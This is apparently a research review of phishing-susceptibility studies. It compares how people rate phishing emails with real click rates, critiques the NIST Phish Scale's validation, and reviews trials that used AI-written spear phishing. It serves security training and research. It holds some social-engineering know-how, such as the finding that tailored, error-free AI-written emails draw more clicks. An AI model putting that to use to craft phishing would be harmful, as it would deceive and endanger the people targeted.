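Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose Cara calls 16 of the 20 phishing emails and 6 of the 20 harmless ones suspicious. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or 1.37. Dan calls 19 phishing emails and 13 harmless ones suspicious, so his d′ is 1.64 − 0.39, or 1.26. Dan scores slightly lower because he distrusts nearly everything, but that habit might protect him very well from real phishing at home.

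Hakim and colleagues used a model that keeps these two traits apart:

rating = general suspicion + sensitivity × email's average rating + effect of previous email + effect of previous rating

A person's general suspicion raises all their ratings, while sensitivity describes how closely their ratings follow the differences between emails. The researchers call for a study that measures both traits and real behaviour in the same people, which could show which trait better predicts clicks. The last two terms capture the influence of order. Students tended to give ratings close to the one they had just given, but they also rated an email as safer if the one before it was more suspicious. Hakim and colleagues randomised the order for each student, which spreads these effects across the emails. The effects would not be spread out this way if everyone on a panel saw the emails in the same order.

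The behaviour score in Florida was also different from a click rate. Participants got one point if they opened at least one of the 60 emails, another if they clicked at least one link, and a third if they submitted information at least once. Assuming that the software recorded every open, the scores would work like this:

| What a participant did in 30 days | Score |
|---|---|
| Opened nothing | 0 |
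| Opened one email and clicked nothing | 1 |
| Opened all 60 and clicked nothing | 1 |
| Clicked one link | 2 |
| Clicked 30 links | 2 |
| Clicked one link and submitted information | 3 |

The score counts opening an email as a sign of susceptibility, though people often open a message to decide whether it is genuine. It also gives the same two points for one click and for 30. A correlation with the number of clicks could be stronger or weaker than −0.21.

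Age may explain part of the link, because older participants tended to do worse on the test and to be more susceptible to phishing at home. Test scores might predict less among people of similar age. The participants also took the test after the 30 days of phishing emails, so the study did not test whether scores predict later behaviour. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues say that predicting future fraud will require studies that test people first and then follow them.

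The test would miss most of the people who are most susceptible, although a subheading in *Older age shown as major risk factor in falling for phishing scams*, from the University of Florida's McKnight Brain Institute, describes it as a "strong indicator of who is most susceptible". Suppose a company tested 1,000 employees and gave extra training to the 100 with the lowest scores. With a correlation of −0.21, that group would include only about 18 of the 100 most susceptible employees, compared with 10 if the company had chosen people at random.

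In *Replication*, an earlier study, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) gave a phishing detection task to members of the Security Behavior Observatory, a long-term project that records what happens on people's computers. Those who did well also reported better security intentions, but scores were unrelated to whether people's computers contained malicious software or files or had visited malicious web addresses. This suggests that doing well on a detection task is a poor guide to security in general, even when it agrees with what people say about themselves. It doesn't contradict the Florida result, because malicious software can arrive in many ways besides phishing.

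### What people say they would click

In one comparison, people's own estimates of how likely they were to click predicted clicks even less well than test scores did. At the end of the original field experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to click on 21 phishing emails they had not received, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks* (Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of 2.30 for the younger participants and 1.96 for the older ones. But older women had been the most susceptible to the real emails, so using these ratings to decide which age group needed more help would have led to the wrong choice.

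More broadly, TED contrasts people's low estimates of their own risk with the 43% who clicked at least once. That comparison is unfair to the participants because they had 21 chances to click over three weeks, and a 2.6% chance each time is enough to produce 43%. Someone who says they probably wouldn't click on a single phishing email they are shown is usually right. The difference between the age groups is the worrying result, because both groups answered the same kind of question.

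*SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing susceptibility, counts six studies that measured it only through surveys, and warns that biased answers may make such surveys a poor guide to real behaviour.

### The missing test with AI-written emails

No published study seems to have compared ordinary people's ratings with real clicks on the same AI-written emails. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a separate review of 56 papers on AI-written phishing, notes that user studies often measure only whether people find the messages credible or recognise them as phishing. Francia and colleagues cite the Arizona study as a useful comparison between the laboratory and the field, but they have no click data to compare with their own ratings.

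Sending out the emails from an existing survey wouldn't be enough to test whether suspicion ratings predict clicks, because the survey may have too few raters per email. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, for example, had people rate 35 emails that AI had written from Instagram posts, but only about three people rated each email. Raters were less suspicious when the sender seemed credible (a correlation of −0.44), which is plausible, but an average of three ratings is too noisy to rank individual emails. If these raters agreed with one another as little as those in the earlier example, the averages would have a reliability of about 0.35, which could hide even a fairly strong link with clicks.

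A study would need many more emails to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.22. It would take about 160 different emails, each rated by about 46 people and sent to about 40 targets. That is about 6,400 messages, fewer than in some of the workplace trials. Sending each email to more people would also help, but less efficiently. With 400 targets per email, the study would still need almost 90 emails, or about 35,000 messages.

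This design works for generic phishing, where many people receive the same text. AI-written spear phishing is harder to test because each email goes to only one person, so it has no meaningful click rate. Researchers could instead have a panel rate every email and check whether the ones that got clicks had looked less suspicious. The Braunschweig trial delivered 3,177 tailored emails, enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.05. But showing the panel emails about identifiable employees would add to the privacy problem, and the raters couldn't tell whether the details were true. The recipients could tell, but if they rated their emails afterwards, they would already know whether they had clicked.

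## How well do expert difficulty ratings predict clicks?

Expert ratings probably predict which phishing emails will get more clicks, but the evidence is weaker than the headline numbers make it look. In the largest test at a single company, employees clicked twice as often on emails that the security staff had rated hard to detect as on those rated easy. But the company used only 19 different emails, and the published scores don't explain the staff's ratings. Nobody seems to have tested expert ratings on AI-written emails.

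Companies want difficulty ratings because a click rate is hard to interpret without them. If the click rate falls from 15% to 7%, employees may have become more careful, or the trainer may have chosen an email that was easier to spot. Rozema and Davis warn that a company could reach a target click rate of about 2% just by sending easy emails.

### Scoring an email with the Phish Scale

The NIST Phish Scale combines the number of cues in an email with its premise alignment. Dawkins and Jacobs give trainers this table:

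| | Weak alignment (10 or less) | Medium alignment (11–17) | Strong alignment (18 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues (1–8) | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues (9–14) | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues (15 or more) | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

The trainer calculates premise alignment from five elements, each scored 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The trainer adds the scores for the four elements that make an email harder to detect, then subtracts the score for the fifth, which is how much training or warning the recipients have had.

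Take an invented training email saying that the office car park will be repainted, with a link to a map of temporary spaces. It has two spelling mistakes, a display name that hides the sender's address, link text that hides the web address, no logo, a generic greeting, no contact details and a deadline. It also resembles a routine business notice, which counts as a cue too. That makes nine cues, or "some". The trainer might score its alignment like this for two groups of employees:

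| Element | Staff who drive to the office | Staff who work from home |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles a workplace process | 6 | 2 |
| Relevant to the recipients' work | 4 | 0 |
| Fits current events | 6 | 0 |
| Raises worry about not clicking | 2 | 0 |
| Training or warnings (subtracted) | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | 16 (medium) | 0 (weak) |

The email is moderately difficult for the drivers and moderately to least difficult for the home workers.

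In this example, the email's resemblance to a business notice adds a cue, which makes the email count as easier to detect, but also raises the alignment score, which makes it count as harder. The list of cues includes both mistakes that make people suspicious and tactics that persuade them.

### Did NIST already know the click rates?

NIST researchers Steves, Greene and Theofanos introduced the scale in *A Phish Scale* (2019) and applied it to seven phishing exercises at their own agency. They took the cues from earlier research, but used the click rates from these exercises to decide how many cues count as few, some or many.

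| Email | Cues | Alignment | Difficulty | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director | 7 | High | Very | 49.3% |
| Warning about web use | 14 | High | Very | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 8 | High | Very | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | 11 | Medium | Moderately | 11.6% |
| Order confirmation | 18 | Medium | Moderately | 9.1% |
| Security token | 12 | Medium | Moderately | 8.7% |
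| Valentine's card | 13 | Low | Moderately to least | 11.0% |

The ratings fit the click rates well, partly because the researchers set the category boundaries after seeing the results. The email warning about web use had 14 cues and a 43.8% click rate. If the "many" category had started at 14 cues instead of 15, the scale would have rated that email as only moderately difficult.

The cue counts also made no difference to the ratings in this table. Every email with high alignment is rated very difficult and every email with medium alignment is rated moderately difficult, so alignment alone would have produced the same ratings. Alignment was the less objective of the two measures. The researchers assigned it themselves, with advice from the trainers, and for the voicemail email they drew on a survey of the recipients, which a trainer rating an email before sending it would not have.

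Five of the emails went to one department of about 70 people, so their click rates are imprecise. Steves and colleagues called the scale preliminary and asked others to test it on more emails. A journal version, which NIST (2020) announced, scored alignment numerically instead of using loose categories. Slides from NIST list click rates from 3.2% to 49.3% for ten exercises, and seven of these rates match those in the table.

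### Twice the clicks, but 0.7% of the variance

Rozema and Davis ran a much larger trial at a US financial technology company. Each of the 12,511 employees received one email, chosen at random from 19 templates. Security staff had sorted the templates into three levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,721 | 7.0% |
| Medium | 2,279 | 8.7% |
| Hard | 4,511 | 15.0% |

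Hard emails had 2.1 times the click rate of easy ones. Yet the paper also reports that difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variance in clicks, which sounds as if the ratings were almost useless. Both results can be true, because the variance here is between individual people, each of whom either clicked or didn't. For an outcome like that:

share explained = variance between the levels' click rates / (p × (1 − p))

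Here p is the overall click rate, about 10.2% according to the table, so the denominator is 0.102 × 0.898, or 0.092. The variance between the three levels, weighted by the number of emails, is 0.0013. It is small because 7%, 8.7% and 15% are all close to 10.2% on a scale from 0 to 100%. Dividing gives 1.5%, which is twice the reported figure but still tiny. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

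Even an excellent difficulty rating would explain little of the variance in whether individual recipients click. Suppose that half of a company's phishing emails never get a click and the other half get clicks from 20% of recipients. With a scale that separated the two halves perfectly, the security team would know exactly which emails were dangerous, but the scale would explain only 11% of the variance (0.01/0.09). The other 89% is variation among the recipients of the dangerous emails, four out of five of whom still don't click.

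Difficulty ratings are therefore little help in predicting whether one employee will click, because the best guess is that they won't, even for a hard email. But a company that sends 1,000 hard emails instead of 1,000 easy ones should expect about 150 clicks instead of 70.

For the same reason, the 0.7% doesn't mean that the experts did worse than the students in Arizona, whose suspicion ratings explained about 5% of the variation in click rates between emails. Averaging across recipients had already removed most of the effect of individual luck from those click rates.

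### Thousands of employees, 19 emails

The p-value for the effect of difficulty is below 0.001, but the calculation treats every employee as a separate piece of evidence. This is reasonable for testing whether these particular hard emails got more clicks than these particular easy ones. But a trainer wants to know whether the next email rated hard will get more clicks than the next one rated easy, and the evidence for that is 19 emails.

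All the employees who received the same email reacted to the same subject line and story. If one hard email happened to mention a benefit that everyone was waiting for, that coincidence alone could produce hundreds of extra clicks. Sending the email to ten times as many people would measure its click rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show how often people click on other hard emails.

How much this matters depends on how widely click rates vary among emails with the same rating. Rozema and Davis don't publish a click rate for each template. Their appendix gives cue counts and alignment scores for only 18 templates (eight easy, three medium and seven hard). The table below therefore uses three assumed levels of variation. For each, it shows how strong the evidence for the eight-percentage-point gap would be, and how often a new hard email would get more clicks than a new easy one if the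 gap were real.

| Standard deviation within each level (assumed) | Gap in standard errors | Hard email gets more clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7.7 | Over 99% of the time |
| 5 points | 3.1 | 87% |
| 10 points | 1.5 | 71% |

If each employee counts separately, the gap is almost 13 standard errors. With a spread of 5 points between emails, it would be about 3 standard errors, which is still good evidence. With a spread of 10 points, it would be 1.5, which could easily be due to chance.

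### The spread at 36 organisations

A larger collection of emails suggests the spread can be wide. Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025), in *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, analysed 96 phishing campaigns at 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries. Two raters applied the Phish Scale independently.

| Difficulty | Average of the campaigns' click rates | Standard deviation | Click rate of all emails combined |
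|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 6.5% | 7.7 points | 8.4% |
| Moderately to least | 6.9% | 5.4 points | 9.2% |
| Moderately | 11.8% | 10.6 points | 6.9% |
| Very | 14.8% | 9.8 points | 11.4% |

When every campaign counts equally, click rates rise with difficulty, and the most difficult emails again have about twice the click rate of the least difficult. But the standard deviations are about as large as the gaps between levels, or larger. If click rates followed a bell curve, a very difficult campaign would have a higher click rate than a least difficult one about 75% of the time, and a higher rate than a moderately difficult one only 58% of the time. The 58% is close to the 57% for the Arizona students. Part of the spread here comes from differences between organisations, so emails sent within one company would probably be easier to rank.

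When every email counts equally, click rates no longer follow the difficulty ratings, and moderately difficult emails have the lowest rate. This is because a few huge campaigns dominate the totals. One campaign accounts for 70% of the very difficult emails, and six campaigns at one organisation account for 58% of the moderately difficult ones. Clicks at that organisation fell sharply after the first four campaigns, perhaps because employees had learned to expect them.

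Braun and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters less than other factors, such as the email's story and the economic sector. Emails warning of a compromised account, for example, had a click rate of 3.3%, compared with 12.5% for those about limited offers and events. The researchers recommend rethinking how trainers measure difficulty. But their analysis may slightly understate how well the scale predicts clicks, because it also controlled for whether an email was tailored to the organisation. Tailoring is a large part of what premise alignment measures, so some of the scale's predictive power may have been attributed to tailoring.

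### Ratings that don't match the scores

Rozema and Davis present their result as the first large-scale validation of the Phish Scale. The scores in their appendix make it doubtful that the ratings came from the scale at all. Three of the templates have the same number of cues and the same alignment:

| Template | Cues | Alignment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undelivered email (Google) | 16 | High | Easy |
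| Mobile device restricted | 16 | High | Medium |
| Performance review | 16 | High | Hard |

No rule based on cues and alignment could give these three emails different ratings. Under the paper's own version of the NIST table, all three should be medium. Only four of the 18 listed templates have the rating the table would give them. None of the seven "hard" emails qualifies as hard, and two, both about software vulnerabilities, should be easy. The paper describes hard emails as having few cues and high alignment, but those in the appendix have 14 to 18 cues. On average, they have slightly more cues and lower alignment than the "easy" ones.

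The appendix may contain errors, in which case the scale could have worked as reported. Or the raters may have let their overall impression override the scores. The doubling of clicks would then be evidence that experienced security staff can recognise a dangerous email, but it wouldn't validate NIST's formula. Click rates for each template would settle much of this, because anyone could then regroup the emails by their published scores and check whether the pattern held.

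### Could an outsider rate premise alignment?

The raters in that trial worked in the company's IT security team. Two rated each template independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. They knew which notices employees normally received, and since the company ran regular phishing simulations, they may also have remembered what had worked before.

Dawkins and Jacobs, writing for NIST, say that nobody can score alignment without knowing the recipients' work, and that the rater should understand their workplace culture. One of their examples is an email about a missed chat message. It fits well if the organisation sends such notifications by email and poorly if they normally appear in an app, so a researcher at another institution would have to guess the score.

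In the study by Braun and colleagues, the two raters came from outside the organisations that received the emails, and the research team didn't know the organisations' names. The raters agreed with a kappa of 0.65, which the researchers call substantial. But two outsiders can agree because they share the same mistaken idea of what a typical office is like. To find out whether outsiders are good enough, researchers would have to compare their ratings with insiders' ratings of the same emails, and both with clicks.

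Even people inside an organisation can find the scale hard to apply. In *How to Scale a Phish*, Dawkins and Jacobs (2023) asked trainers to try it in their own organisations. Only five organisations took part, and 40% of participants found items related to premise alignment difficult or very difficult to apply. Some saw little difference between an email resembling a workplace process and being relevant to the workplace. Still, 80% thought the scale was useful.

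### Predicting difficulty with a computer model

A computer model can learn from past clicks which features make an email effective, rather than applying a fixed formula. In *Avoiding the Hook*, Sutter, Bozkir and colleagues (2022) sent 144 different phishing emails to 31,940 students and staff at a Swiss university. They then trained a model to sort the emails into easy, medium and difficult categories, defined by click rate. Software measured some of the features, such as the tone of the text, but people had to score others by hand.

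At best, the model put 68% of emails in the right class, compared with about a third for guessing if the classes were the same size. Whether an email fitted the recipients' workplace was one of the most important features, which supports NIST's emphasis on premise alignment.

The 68% comes from emails that the model hadn't seen in training, which makes it a fairer test than NIST's original seven exercises. But it is the best of several results, and with 144 emails, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Sutter and colleagues say that a lack of data limited the model, which had only 144 emails to learn from even though almost 32,000 people took part.

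Most of the model's mistakes are more likely to have happened because it missed things that matter to recipients, or had too few examples to learn how features work together, than because the click rates were noisy. Each email went to about 2,000 people, so a click rate of 11% is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. In the data used to test the Arizona students' ratings, each email went to about 40 people.

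### When AI removes the cues

If an attacker used a language model to correct the two spelling mistakes in the car park email, the count would fall from nine cues to seven, and the rating for employees who drive to work would rise from "moderately difficult" to "very difficult". Two typos seem unlikely to make that much difference to clicks.

Better writing doesn't remove cues that come from how the attacker sends the email, such as a misleading sender name, a hidden web address or an imitation domain. Urgency and requests for passwords may also remain, because they are part of the story. But a well-written email often has eight or fewer cues, and the scale then rates it moderately difficult if its alignment is weak and very difficult otherwise. If a security team had 50 polished, work-related emails, they would all get the same rating.

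Tailoring could even make an email look easier to detect, because the scale adds a cue if an email seems to come from a colleague or offers something "just for you". An AI system that mentions a coworker and a shared project might therefore add cues while making the email more convincing, as it did in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

Rozema and Davis question whether the scale is still relevant to AI-written phishing, which lacks the traditional flaws. That criticism applies mainly to the cues. Premise alignment may become more important, because an AI-written email can still be about a system the company doesn't use. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, GPT-4's version of the supervisor's request had more than four times the click rate of its job offer. We would expect that order from premise alignment, but anyone who scored those emails now would already know the click rates, as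 NIST's researchers did when they scored theirs.

*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a collection of artificial workplace emails for studying phishing, labels cues such as urgent language and generic greetings. The labels are partly based on the NIST scale but leave out premise alignment, the part of the scale most likely to separate one well-written email from another.

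A better test would use the full alignment score, from −8 to 32, instead of three broad categories. Insiders and outsiders would rate a set of AI-written emails before a company sent each one to several hundred randomly chosen employees. If the scores correlated with click rates at 0.5, the researchers would need about 29 emails to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. If the correlation were 0.3, they would need about 85, more than four times as many as in the trial by Rozema and Davis.

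## Do rating studies and live trials agree about AI-written messages?

Rating studies and live trials mostly agree about which kinds of phishing work better. In both, tailored AI-written emails do better than generic ones and much better than old scam emails. The two kinds of study seem to disagree about whether AI writes phishing as well as people do, largely because they have compared AI with different human writers. They clearly disagree about how many people click. Almost nobody has tested whether the individual AI-written emails that raters find convincing are also the ones that targets click on.

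| Claim | Ratings and stated clicks | Real clicks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring helps | Francia and colleagues: stated clicks rose from 31.9% to 43.0% with more detail | Czybik and colleagues: about 80% more clicks than for generic emails | Yes |
| Every added detail helps | Francia and colleagues: average ratings rose at each level | Czybik and colleagues: 12.7%, 12.1% and 6.3% clicked as profiles got longer | Unclear |
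| AI beats old scam emails | Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues: suspicion of 2.75 for AI and 4.44 for archived phishing | Heiding and colleagues: 54% clicked on AI emails and 12% on a scam email | Yes |
| AI matches human writers | Francia, Taylor and colleagues: 28.0% stated clicks for AI and 21.3% for students | Bethany and colleagues: 12.2% for AI and 10.9% for a human. Czybik and colleagues: 10.4% for AI and 24.2% for a human | Depends on the human |
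| How many people click | Francia and colleagues: 36.9% of answers | Czybik and colleagues: 10.4% of tailored AI emails | No |

### Tailoring and the amount of detail

In the survey by Francia and colleagues, each extra level of detail raised an email's convincingness by about 2.4 points and multiplied the odds that participants said they would click by 1.28. Participants said they would click 1.35 times as often on the most detailed emails as on the least detailed. Among Braunschweig employees with public information online, tailored AI emails had about 1.8 times the click rate of generic ones, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.5. The survey's factor of 1.35 falls inside that interval, so the two studies could even agree on the size of the effect. But the comparison is loose because the survey's least detailed emails already named the recipient's employer, and the Braunschweig emails also used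 different stories.

Francia and colleagues also describe an experiment called SpearSim, in which some of the people writing phishing messages had plenty of information about their target and others had very little. Those with more information deceived more recipients.

In the second row of the table, ratings rose with every added detail, while clicks fell among the people with the longest profiles. These results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the survey gave each participant emails at all four levels of detail, whereas the Braunschweig trial compared three groups of different people. Suppose that professors, who have long profiles, would click on 3% of emails without personal details and 6% of emails with them, while technicians, who have short profiles, would click on 6% and 12%. Details would double the click rate in both groups, but professors would still click half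 as often as technicians. The generic emails drew too few clicks to rule out a difference like this between the real groups.

Accuracy could also explain the difference. Survey participants supplied their own details, while the Braunschweig models had to find details on the web. Both results would make sense if accurate details help and a longer profile gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

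### Which humans did AI compete against?

Raters tend to judge AI-written messages at least as good as human-written ones. In the text-message study, participants placed slightly more of GPT-4's messages than of the students' messages above their click marker. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Olea and colleagues in which 160 undergraduates often judged AI-written emails to be legitimate. LLM judges favored AI more strongly, rating the Instagram-based emails far more persuasive than archived phishing emails.

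In live trials, professionals have usually done as well as AI or better. GPT-4 and a communications professional performed about equally in the trial by Bethany and colleagues. In Hoxhunt's 2023 trial, emails by professional testers had a 4.2% click rate, compared with 2.9% for ChatGPT's. In the Braunschweig trial, emails that a researcher tailored by hand had more than twice the click rate of the AI's emails. The main exception is a trial at a financial company, where an AI-written survey invitation drew ten times as many clicks as a human-written account warning, but the two emails used different pretexts.

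Most of this disagreement comes from which human-written messages the AI messages were compared with. The rating studies used archived scams or messages students wrote in a hurry, while the live trials used messages by professional writers or phishing researchers. When Heiding and colleagues sent real targets an old scam email, AI-written emails easily outperformed it, as they do in the rating studies. The archive is also a doubtful sample of human writing, because Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues note that some of its emails from 2023 onward may already have been written with AI.

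A direct test would be to show raters the human-written and AI-written spear phishing messages from Braunschweig without saying who or what wrote each one. If they rated the two sets equally, they would be missing whatever made 24% of targets click on one set and 10% on the other. Showing raters these messages raises a privacy problem, which would be smaller if the recipients agreed first.

### Why 37% and 10% don't match

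Survey participants, who were American workers on a paid research platform, said they would open the link in 37% of the emails. Employees in Braunschweig, who were German university staff and had received a warning, clicked on 10% of theirs. Click rates can differ this much even between workplaces of the same type. Among the US health care institutions studied by Gordon and colleagues, the institutions' median click rates ranged from 7% to 31%.

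Part of the gap arises because survey participants had to read every email, while many real targets never open theirs. At the university where Bethany and colleagues worked, 50.3% opened the phishing email. If the same share did so in Braunschweig, which has no published open rate, the click rate among people who opened the email would be about 21% (10.4/0.503). That would account for roughly 10 of the 27 percentage points between the two results. Survey participants also had no option to ignore an email, so some who would have done so may have chosen the link.

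Stated click rates aren't always higher than real ones. Volunteers in the trial by Heiding and colleagues clicked on 54% of the AI's emails, well above the survey's 37%. No single adjustment could turn the survey's figure into both 10% and 54%, so a stated click rate can't be used to forecast real clicks without evidence about the people who will receive the emails.

### Emails that people judged and researchers sent

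A comparison of ratings and live clicks is stronger when both are for the same emails. For AI-written phishing, only a few small comparisons do this, and none was designed to test raters.

In 2023, IBM compared a phishing email written by ChatGPT with one written by its own social engineers, who test companies' security by deceiving employees with the companies' permission. ChatGPT's email was about career advancement and seemed to come from a human resources manager. The human team researched the organisation and wrote about a real employee wellness programme. Two of the three organisations that had agreed to take part withdrew after reading both emails because they expected the emails to succeed too often.

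The organisation that stayed was a health care company with about 1,600 employees, according to Axios' *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good* (2023). Half the employees received ChatGPT's email and half received the human team's. TechRepublic reports click rates of 11% for ChatGPT and 14% for the human team. If each email went to 800 people, the 95% interval for the human team's lead of 3 percentage points runs from about −0.2 to 6.2, so the lead could be due to chance. Employees also reported ChatGPT's email more often.

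The evidence is mixed on whether the organisations that withdrew were right to worry. At the company that stayed, both emails had higher click rates than the usual 8% in its monthly tests with standard templates, but lower than the 18% that IBM's team averages elsewhere. The emails' effect at the two organisations that withdrew is unknown. If organisations often refuse emails that look too convincing, published click rates will come disproportionately from less convincing emails and more confident employers.

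The Braunschweig trial came closer to comparing ratings with clicks. Czybik and colleagues showed people who clicked a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise and linking to a short survey, which 19 of the 498 clickers completed. These respondents found the AI-written generic email more plausible than the human-written one, rating them 4.75 and 2.50 on average on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the AI-written email had a slightly lower click rate, 3.7% compared with 4.1%.

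Raters seem to have preferred the less effective email, but only a few people rated each one. The paper gives two different counts of how many people rated the AI-written generic email, two and four. It must be four, because two whole-number ratings can't average 4.75, the score reported for that email. Only two people rated the human-written email, and the reported average and standard deviation are only possible if one answered 1 and the other answered 4. If the person who answered 1 had answered 5 instead, the human-written email would have averaged 4.5, almost the same as the AI-written one.

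More responses from people who clicked wouldn't have helped much, because everyone in the survey had clicked. Suppose one email fools 200 people out of 1,000 and another fools 20, and the people fooled by either email rate it 5 out of 6. Both emails get the same score, although the first is ten times as effective, because the people who found the second email ridiculous and deleted it never see the survey.

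The respondents also knew by then that the email was fake. One of them gave the lowest plausibility score to an email they had just clicked on, which may reflect hindsight more than how plausible the email had seemed. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the human-written email seemed less plausible because it resembled earlier training exercises. That could be true, but employees who recognised it and didn't click had no chance to say so.

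The human-written email didn't have a clearly higher click rate either. Its lead was 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.9 to 1.6, which includes zero. Among employees with public information online, the AI-written email had the higher click rate.

Before the trial, ten volunteers at the research institute compared samples from several language models without knowing which model had written them, and the researchers used the favourite model to write the spear phishing emails. They also picked the generic email they thought best from three written by GPT-4o. They didn't send the rejected emails, so nobody can tell whether those would have done worse. Sending each rejected generic email to a few hundred employees would have tested the researchers' judgement with little extra effort.

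### Why people judge one way and act another

People who rate phishing are usually alert to it. Baillon and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments draw attention to phishing and remove the distractions of a normal day. Even general information about phishing reduced clicks in their field experiment, and a consent form that mentions simulated phishing is a much stronger warning. Still, in an experiment cited by Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants who were looking for phishing missed 47% of it. Alertness should also have lowered the survey's stated clicks in Braunschweig, but they exceeded the real ones, so other causes must have outweighed it.

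Raters often lack the knowledge that makes an email believable or absurd to its target. IBM's social engineers normally avoid survey emails because people tend to ignore them or treat them as a warning sign. They made an exception after finding that the company had recently launched a wellness programme that employees liked. An outsider rating the email would see a survey from a stranger, without knowing that employees were already familiar with the programme it asked about. IBM's team believes this familiarity helped their email beat the AI-written one, although a single pair of emails isn't enough to prove it.

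Raters are also asked to think about a message, whereas a target may be rushing to clear an inbox before a meeting. *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020) compared the survey answers of 397 hospital employees with whether they had clicked the link in a phishing email they received about six weeks earlier. Employees who intended to follow the security rules were not significantly less likely to have clicked, but those who reported a heavy workload were more likely to have.

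That result is limited because the intention question asked about security policies in general, not a particular email, and only 13% of the employees contacted were in the final sample. People who had clicked may also have remembered being busy because it gave them an excuse. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* also mentions workload, fatigue and "automatic habits", but says its data can't separate these causes. Distler's finding about time pressure gives the workload explanation some further support.

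Many targets never open the email, so they don't see the text that raters judge. Some subject lines attract more attention than others, so this affects which emails get more clicks as well as the overall click rate. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, 54.7% of recipients opened the human-written job offer and 36.1% opened the human-written email about eclipse glasses, but more clicked on the eclipse email (6.7%, against 4.5% for the job offer). Among those who opened them, about 19% clicked on the eclipse email and 8% on the job offer. A panel that saw only the body of each email would be judging how likely people were to click after opening it. IBM's team suspected that the very long subject line of ChatGPT's email had put people off opening it.

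People don't click on everything they believe. Most genuine newsletters are credible and still go unread. Kleitman and colleagues showed 150 psychology students 40 emails and asked how malicious each one seemed and, separately, whether they would keep it, delete it or look for more information. They separated the questions partly because a person may ignore a phishing email out of lack of interest rather than suspicion. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, stated willingness to click was also lower than convincingness.

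People also click on emails they find suspicious. Those who had clicked on the AI-written spear phishing in Braunschweig were asked whether they had suspected something was wrong, and their answers averaged 3.6 on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. Curiosity was their strongest reason for clicking, averaging 4.0. Only 14 to 19 people answered these questions, and some may have claimed a suspicion they never had. Still, a suspicion rating would not identify anyone who clicks to find out whether an email is real.

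Raters' alertness could lower the stated click rate for every email without changing how the emails rank, but a rater who doesn't know that the company has a wellness programme may rank them in the wrong order.

### How well judgements work in other fields

Designers of health campaigns have faced this problem for decades, because they want to know which advertisement will work before they pay to run it. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe collected 151 comparisons between two persuasive messages. For each pair, researchers had measured both how persuasive people judged the messages to be and how much the messages changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The message rated more persuasive was the more effective one in 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rank by rating and their rank by effect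 was close to zero (−0.05).

If the 151 comparisons were independent, the interval around the 58% would run from about 50% to 66%. Using the Arizona students' suspicion ratings to pick the more effective of two phishing emails would give the right answer about 57% of the time, which is well within that interval.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people predict which messages will persuade. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a study by Joshua Kalla of Yale University and colleagues at Berkeley, which covered 172 political messages. Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance, and the professionals did no better than the public.

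*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, which defenders of ratings can cite as support. O'Keefe argues that such correlations mostly reflect differences between people rather than between messages. A smoker who already plans to quit may praise every anti-smoking advertisement and then quit, while a committed smoker dislikes them all and keeps smoking. Ratings would then correlate with quitting even if none of the advertisements had any effect. The same problem arises when a trusting employee finds every phishing email convincing.

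Researchers still disagree about whether ratings predict a message's actual effect. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) defends the use of ratings, citing a randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. In that trial, higher initial ratings of vaping-prevention advertisements were associated with lower susceptibility to vaping later. This is better evidence than ratings and attitudes collected at the same time. But to show that ratings can identify the more effective advertisements, a study has to compare many advertisements, each with its own average rating and measured effect.

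Phishing ratings may well do better than O'Keefe's 58%, because phishing emails can differ far more in their effects than persuasive messages often do. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of choices such as telling a story or presenting both sides of an argument. The typical effect was a correlation of about 0.10, comparable to the difference between persuading 45% and 55% of an audience. Such a small difference is hard for a judge to detect. The supervisor's request and the job offer in the trial by Bethany and colleagues differed far more.

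On the other hand, people who rate a health advertisement and people who see it on television both know that it is trying to persuade them. People who rate phishing messages usually know that the messages are phishing, which an attacker has to hide from real targets. Rating is therefore less like the real situation for phishing than for health advertisements.

### The case for using ratings anyway

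Campaign designers know that ratings are imperfect, but a quicker, less accurate test can still be worth having because the National Communication Association describes a small trial run of a campaign as time-consuming, expensive and highly impractical. The case for ratings is stronger for phishing, where a trial run also means deceiving people. The survey by Francia and colleagues took a typical participant about half an hour, or roughly 90 hours for all 180, and didn't involve sending false emails to anyone's workplace.

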